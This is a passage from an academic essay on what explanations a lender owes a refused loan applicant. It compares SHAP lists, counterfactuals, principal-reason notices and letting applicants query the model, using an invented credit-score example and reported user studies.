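John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer who refuses an application can give reasons, but often can't say what produced the decision. When people justify their decisions, they talk about what they believed and wanted, not about their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions should be explained in the same practical way. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object that defenders of a right to explanation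 demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

Two arguments for a right to explanation avoid this objection. Vredenburgh applies the right to any institution with the relevant kind of power, and Jongepier and Keymolen make the same demand of people and machines. If human officials also fail to explain themselves, this may only show that they should do better.

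Other philosophers defend the double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because computer scientists already have cheap tools for explaining algorithms. A program is also easier to test than a loan officer, and it may decide every application a bank receives, so a bad rule affects more people than one prejudiced officer would. These are good reasons to demand more testing of algorithms, but they don't show that every applicant should receive the results.

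### What each ground requires

The moral grounds require different explanations of the same refusal. The last column of the table covers whether the lender could meet each requirement by sending the applicant the SHAP values (−4 for income, +8 for debt and −18 for credit history).

| Ground | What the explanation must contain | Would the feature-relevance list do? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | The rule, the main reasons for it and what helps people meet it | No. It omits the rule and its reasons, and the +8 hides the fact that repaying debt would help |
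| Deliberative agency | Enough to understand the choice and plan around it | Rarely, because the applicant can't tell what the numbers mean for the next application |
| Trust | An accurate account of how the lender used the data | Partly, if the lender also explains the baseline |
| Proper consideration | The considerations used and why the lender may use them | Partly. It names the considerations but gives no grounds for using them |
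| Legitimate power | Public grounds for the rule and for the lender's authority | No, since it covers one person and gives no grounds |
| Respect for the individual | The reasons that apply to this person's case | No. It concerns this person, but only compares them with an average |

The list is most useful when the applicant mainly needs to know what happened to their data, but even then it would be better to show how their points add up to 30. If the lender used a complex model, there would be no such sum to show, and the list might be a reasonable part of the answer.

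The lender has a duty to consider people properly before it refuses anyone, and feature-relevance scores could alert its staff to a feature they have no good reason to use. If they remove that feature, they have done part of what they owe applicants without writing to any of them. The lender also doesn't need to write to each applicant to give public grounds for a rule, since it has to publish them only once. But reasons that show respect for a particular person must reach that person and be about their case.

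## Testing explanations by what the recipient can do with them

Lenders that want to explain why they refused a loan have to choose among tools that produce very different explanations, and regulators have to judge the results. Researchers compare explanations in two main ways. One is to rate the tools on technical properties, such as faithfulness, and work out which properties the law requires. The other is to ask what a person can do after reading an explanation, such as find a mistake in their file or get the loan next time.

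According to Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), most research on explainable AI focuses on technical metrics rather than regulatory compliance. Sovrano and colleagues try to connect the two by converting ratings of technical properties into a score for each relevant part of the EU's AI Act.

### Scoring the tools

They chose ten methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys discuss, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The properties fall into three groups:

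- Faithfulness: the explanation includes only features that influenced the output (no false positives), leaves out only features that didn't (no false negatives), and covers everything the model took into account (completeness).
- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations (stability), and nobody can easily manipulate the explanation (adversarial robustness).
- Complexity: the explanation is short (sparsity) and has the right level of detail.

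A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Article 86 gives people an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. For this article, the team treated the absence of false positives, the absence of false negatives, stability and sparsity as mandatory, and adversarial robustness as partly required. They gave completeness and level of detail no weight. A method's score is

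average over the three groups of [ Σ (weight × rating / 5) / Σ weight ]

where each sum runs over the required properties in the group. Methods that only describe a model's average behaviour get no score for Article 86, because it concerns a single decision that somebody has already made.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
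| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that fits the case, RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, and DiCE produces several different counterfactuals. Sovrano and colleagues list only the top three totals, but the other two can be calculated from their ratings. SHAP also scored highest for the instructions that developers must give to organisations using their systems (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76).

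These scores are less exact than they look. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only compare the ten methods with each other and don't prove compliance. When they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, the order of the best methods on each group of properties stayed the same. The ratings matter more. One extra point for RuleSHAP on sparsity would raise its score to 0.73 and put it ahead of Anchors, although SHAP would still be first.

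### What a score of 0.80 leaves out

SHAP's rating of 5 for having no false negatives is hard to accept, because mathematicians have proved that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0. This happens in the invented loan example if the lender compares the applicant with people who only just got a loan. Credit history then gets a value of 0, although four more years of it would have reversed the decision.

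The score also does not depend on the baseline, which is the group the lender compares the applicant with. SHAP gets 0.80 whichever group is used, even though the main reason it lists is credit history when the baseline is all applicants and income when the baseline is applicants who were narrowly approved.

DiCE gets the lowest rating for stability because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. That is a drawback for a lender that wants to treat people alike. But all of those counterfactuals may be true, and someone looking for grounds to complain could learn more from three of them than from one.

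Above all, nobody read an explanation in this study. Sovrano and colleagues define explanations as answers to questions that help people understand something, but they rate only how well a tool extracts information from a model. They set presentation aside because they argue that the law mostly regulates content and a reasonable level of clarity. Their scores can help an engineer choose a tool for the technical file, and LIME's low score is a useful warning. The scores don't measure whether a SHAP list helps a refused applicant, and Sovrano and colleagues leave tests in real deployments to future work.

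A single score per tool would be difficult to defend even with better ratings, because different laws require explanations for different purposes. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. A company director who has to justify relying on a model needs evidence that the model works. Someone injured by a faulty product needs to trace the fault, and a refused applicant may need neither kind of explanation. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds five purposes in EU and French law, including letting people contest decisions, reducing organisations' advantage over people who know less, and controlling how well a system performs. It also distinguishes four audiences: data scientists, the system's operators,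 the citizens it affects, and regulators, judges or auditors.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports interviews in which legal scholars assessed explanations from current tools. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the EU's data protection law. Some of the experts were sceptical of the tools and others optimistic, and some may not have known enough about the tools' technical properties. The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on CK's phone contract, so the experts couldn't assess the explanations against that judgment.

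### Information that can get a decision revoked

Huang and Grote offer a more practical test. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" also covers being reviewed, corrected or rerun.

To justify a model, developers and lenders have to show that it is good enough to use on everybody. They do so with its track record, which takes statistical expertise to assess. An applicant who contests a decision has to find something wrong with one result, usually without such expertise. Contesting a decision also differs from recourse, which assumes that the decision was acceptable and that the lender's advice is honest. An applicant who contests a refusal suspects that the lender is wrong. The lender may not want the applicant to find a mistake, because it could then lose customers or face a claim for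 damages.

How much information an applicant needs depends on what they want to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the first, so the information only has to show a serious possibility of error. This seems right for someone who can see so little of the system, but it makes the applicant dependent on the quality of the review, because a reviewer who only reruns the program on the same file will get the same result.

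The information that helps an applicant needn't be an explanation. If a model's prediction was very uncertain, that doesn't explain the refusal, but it is a good argument for having someone review the case. Huang and Grote also assume for simplicity that no human takes part in the decision. Where a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score, because an officer can misuse a good score or correct a bad one.

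### Discrimination, and people the pattern doesn't fit

Huang and Grote then consider several ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would expose each one. A single counterfactual may be enough to expose discrimination, as in the case of Kenji, who would have got the job if he were white. They require only that the law or some other relevant standard forbids using the feature, and that the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. But this counterfactual is hard to get, because the employer chooses which ones to send.

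A full feature-relevance list can reveal discrimination that the nearest counterfactual misses, because the search for the nearest change may skip features that nobody can change, such as age. In an example from Górski, a list attributes 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55. Górski points out that knowing a model discriminates by age can provide an argument in court. But a lender that wanted to hide the discrimination could send a shortened list, or build its model so that the list looks harmless.

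Someone who suspects discrimination may also want reassurance that a feature made no difference, which a counterfactual about income can't give. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation that changes an irrelevant feature as much as possible and shows that the result stays the same, as in "No matter what your skin color is, the decision would not change."

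Neither kind of statement reveals indirect discrimination. The invented formula has no entry for age, so the lender could truthfully write that the applicant's age made no difference, even though the three points for each year of history put young people at a disadvantage. Figures for whole groups can also mislead, because a model can treat two groups equally on average and still discriminate against one person.

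A decision can also be wrong because a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would have predicted a lower risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause anaemia and fatigue, so diet is a reasonable factor. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has a good argument that he is among the other 5%.

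He can make the argument only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own illness, which is a lot to expect of most patients. He also needs to know why diet counts. A loan applicant likewise needs to know why credit history counts. Suppose the applicant recently moved from another country, where they repaid every debt for 15 years, and their file correctly shows a credit history of two years. If the lender counts years of history because a long record shows that someone pays reliably, the foreign record is a strong reason for a review. If the weights were only fitted to data on past loans, the applicant doesn't know what to argue. Huang and Grote distinguish justification from contestability, but in cases like this the applicant needs the justification for the rule to contest the decision.

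### Four years missing from the file

Errors in the data are simpler, but counterfactuals are bad at revealing them. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The cause might be a typing error, out-of-date records or a wrong formula for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her how low the ratio had to be, she could work out that hers was already lower. But such errors occur at random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick one that exposes them.

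The same mistake could affect the applicant with 30 points. Suppose their credit history is really six years long, but a clerk overlooked their oldest account and entered two. The correct score is 36 − 12 + 18 = 42, so the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant doesn't know about the mistake and has only the lender's explanation to rely on.

A US lender could lawfully send either of two notices, depending on its comparison group. A notice that gives "income" as the reason hides the mistake, because the applicant's income really is 36 and they have no cause to check anything else. A notice that gives "length of credit history" identifies the incorrect entry, but the applicant might still miss the error because the lender doesn't have to say how long it thinks the history is. Six years is less than the average applicant's eight, so the applicant could easily conclude that six years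 was too short. "Your file shows a credit history of two years" would expose the mistake immediately.

A SHAP list has the same weakness. The table shows the list the applicant would receive and the list the correct entry would have produced.

| | Compared with all applicants: file says 2 years | With the correct 6 years | Compared with those just approved: file says 2 years | With the correct 6 years |
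|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −4 | −4 | −14 | −14 |
| Debt | +8 | +8 | +4 | +4 |
| Credit history | −18 | −6 | 0 | +12 |

The applicant sees only the lists based on the wrong entry. To recognise that −18 should be −6, they would have to know that each year is worth three points and that the average history is eight years. With the other baseline, credit history gets 0, so it seems to have had nothing to do with the refusal. Both lists are faithful to the model, because they show accurately what the formula did with the figures it received, but this doesn't help the applicant when the file is wrong.

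The nearest counterfactual, that debts of 1,000 euros would have been low enough, would do some harm. The applicant might sell their car to repay 5,000 euros, and the lender would then approve a loan for which they had already qualified. "With a credit history of six years instead of two, you would have got the loan" is equally true, and the applicant would immediately ask why four years were missing from their record.

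Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show people the record it holds on them and ask whether it is correct, which is much easier than finding the right counterfactual. If something is wrong, the bank fixes it and runs the program again. This costs very little and works equally well for a simple formula and a neural network. Checking the record before the decision would also make sense, since fewer people would then need to complain.

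They say that this guarantees that the bank will find any error in its data, but people don't always remember when they opened an account. This also doesn't catch errors in the calculation. Suppose the file correctly says six years, but the program counts one point a year instead of three. The score is 36 − 12 + 6 = 30, the same as before. The applicant would confirm that every entry was right, and only someone who saw both the rule and the sum would notice the error.

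### A limited number of questions

For the other kinds of error, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals. A person who was refused would run altered versions of their data through the model a limited number of times and see the results. A rejected job applicant could test whether a better personality score would have led to an interview, and then whether a different race would have. The employer couldn't select only the answers that suited it. People could also use facts about their own lives that the organisation doesn't know, without having to disclose them first.

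The applicant whose file is missing four years can discover the problem with a single query. They enter their real figures, an income of 36, debts of 6 and a history of six years, and the model approves the loan, so the lender must have used different figures. That is enough to trigger a review, and a letter from the bank that opened the old account would probably be enough to overturn the refusal. However, this test wouldn't reveal an error in the program itself, such as counting too few points for each year, because the same error would affect the test result.

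The applicant could use the same facility for advice. Keeping the rest of the file unchanged, they might first try debts of 3,000 euros, which gives a score of 36 and a refusal. Debts of 1,000 euros give 40 and an approval, and debts of 2,000 euros give 38 and a refusal. After three questions, they know to within 1,000 euros how much to repay, even if the lender answers only yes or no.

The number of questions must be limited because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Techniques that reduce this risk also work only for a limited number of questions. This limit is a problem for anyone who suspects discrimination, since ten suspect features already have more than a thousand combinations. Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most plausible suspicion or spreading the questions over different kinds of features.

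Another possibility is to change all the suspect features at once to their favoured values. If the favoured value of a feature never makes the outcome worse, a single question shows whether any combination of these changes would have reversed the decision, and further questions can identify which features mattered. In the case where only a white man would have got the interview, this finds the discrimination immediately. It could fail with a model that favours men in one ethnic group and women in another, because some of the changes would cancel each other out.

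People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. A doctor asks the right questions, and a caseworker could do the same for someone refused a loan or a job. Huang and Grote also suggest giving people a short document about the model, with statistics on which features matter most on average. Feature-relevance scores would be quite useful for this, since they would help people choose which few questions to ask.

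Paying caseworkers makes all of this expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. They also acknowledge that people who are already advantaged are better placed to use such information to improve their scores. They argue that their proposal would help, but it needs testing on people who have been refused something. Still, one clear advantage over a better SHAP list is that the applicant decides what to ask.

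### Understanding an explanation and liking it

For a long time, designers of counterfactual explanations rarely tested them with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21% of which included any user test. They then ran their own test with 127 people recruited online.

The participants saw data about drinkers and predicted whether an app would judge each one to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used how much the person had drunk, over what period, their weight, their gender, and whether their stomach was full. In the first 40 cases, participants learned the right answer after each prediction. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that 3 units of alcohol instead of 5 would have kept John under the limit. Another also got a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank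 5 units". A control group got only the answer. In the next 40 cases, nobody got answers or explanations. At the end, everyone rated how satisfied they were with the explanations and how much they trusted the app.

| | Counterfactual (41 people) | Causal (43 people) | Control (43 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in both parts | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, total rating | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
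| Trust, total rating | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but by less than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either. People were still clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more after reading them. If a lender asked customers which of these two kinds of letter they preferred, their clear preference would be poor evidence that the letter had taught them more.

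The participants also did better with features that have only two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than with amounts such as weight. With practice, they improved only on the two-valued features. This is discouraging for lenders, since income, debt and credit history are all amounts. But the participants had to learn about an app from many strangers' cases, while a refused applicant knows their own finances and has a strong reason to read the letter carefully.

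Warren and colleagues also discuss earlier studies that bear more directly on finding errors. In one, people used an app that recommended insulin doses. Those who saw rules contrasting one recommendation with another felt they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation did, but they were no better at predicting what it would recommend and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. In other studies, counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change to produce a different result, helped people notice unfairness in particular cases better than several other kinds did, including explanations based on the influence of each feature. This is some support for using counterfactuals instead of feature-relevance lists to show that a decision had an unlawful ground.

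The proposal to explain which features don't matter has also been tested in an experiment. Mertes and colleagues asked 113 people to predict whether an imaginary program would classify historical documents as forged. The number of words always affected the classification, the colour of the parchment sometimes did, and the year never did. Some participants saw counterfactuals, some saw explanations that changed an irrelevant feature, and others saw both or neither. They made eight predictions and then said which features they thought were relevant. Explanations about irrelevant features significantly improved people's understanding, and they conveyed different aspects of the program than counterfactuals did. The researchers chose forged documents because few people have firm ideas about them. It may be harder to convince loan applicants that something made no difference, because most of them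 have firm ideas about why banks refuse loans.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews research on how explanations affect users. It matters to a refused applicant what such research measures. Satisfaction ratings show whether people like a letter, and prediction tests show whether they have learned how the system behaves. The two can differ widely. In Hong and Roth's small study of language models' explanations, people became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Even someone who could predict the invented formula's results perfectly would not notice the missing four years if nobody told them what was in the file.

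In a more direct experiment, researchers would give people a financial history to learn, send them different kinds of refusal letters, and put mistakes in some of the files. The researchers could count how many mistakes people found and how often people complained about correct decisions. In similar experiments, they could plant an unlawful feature in the model, or let people change their figures and apply again.

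### Which explanation serves which task

The table below applies five tasks to the invented loan refusal, with the credit history wrongly entered as two years. The entries are based mainly on the loan arithmetic and the content of each explanation. The user experiments are relevant mostly to the first task and, to some extent, to the task concerning unlawful grounds.

| Explanation | Understand the refusal | Find the wrong entry | Show an unlawful ground | Change the outcome | Check the system as a whole |
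|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula with the applicant's figures and the cutoff | Yes, if the formula is this simple | Yes, the two years are visible | Yes for features in the formula, but not for indirect effects | Yes, it shows every way to reach 40, though not the side effects | Partly: it shows the rule but not how groups fare under it |
| Comparison with the approved neighbour | Yes, if that was the question | Yes, if it gives both histories | Only if the two people differ in that respect | Partly: it names the history but not the debts | No |
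| Nearest counterfactual | Partly: it shows one thing that mattered | No, it names debt | Rarely, since the search may skip race, sex and age | Yes, if nothing else changes | No |
| Feature-relevance list | Partly, for someone who knows the baseline | Unlikely: −18 is a hint, 0 is misleading | Sometimes, if the list is complete and the lender is honest | No, the +8 hides the benefit of repaying debt | Yes, for an auditor who has many lists and can test the model |
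| Principal reasons under US law | Partly: they name a factor but not how it counted | "Income" hides it, "length of credit history" gives a hint | Only if the lender lists that ground | Partly: they give no amounts and leave out debt | No |
| Justification | It shows why the rule makes sense, but not what happened | No, unless it states the figures | Yes, if it states the real grounds | No | Partly: it gives reasons that others can examine |
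| Letter by a language model | Only as well as the information behind it allows | Only if it quotes the file | Unreliable, as it may omit what influenced the decision | Only if someone has tested the advice | No |
| A limited number of questions to the model | Partly, depending on the questions | Yes, by entering the true figures | Yes for features in the file, if the person thinks to ask | Yes | No, one person has too few questions |
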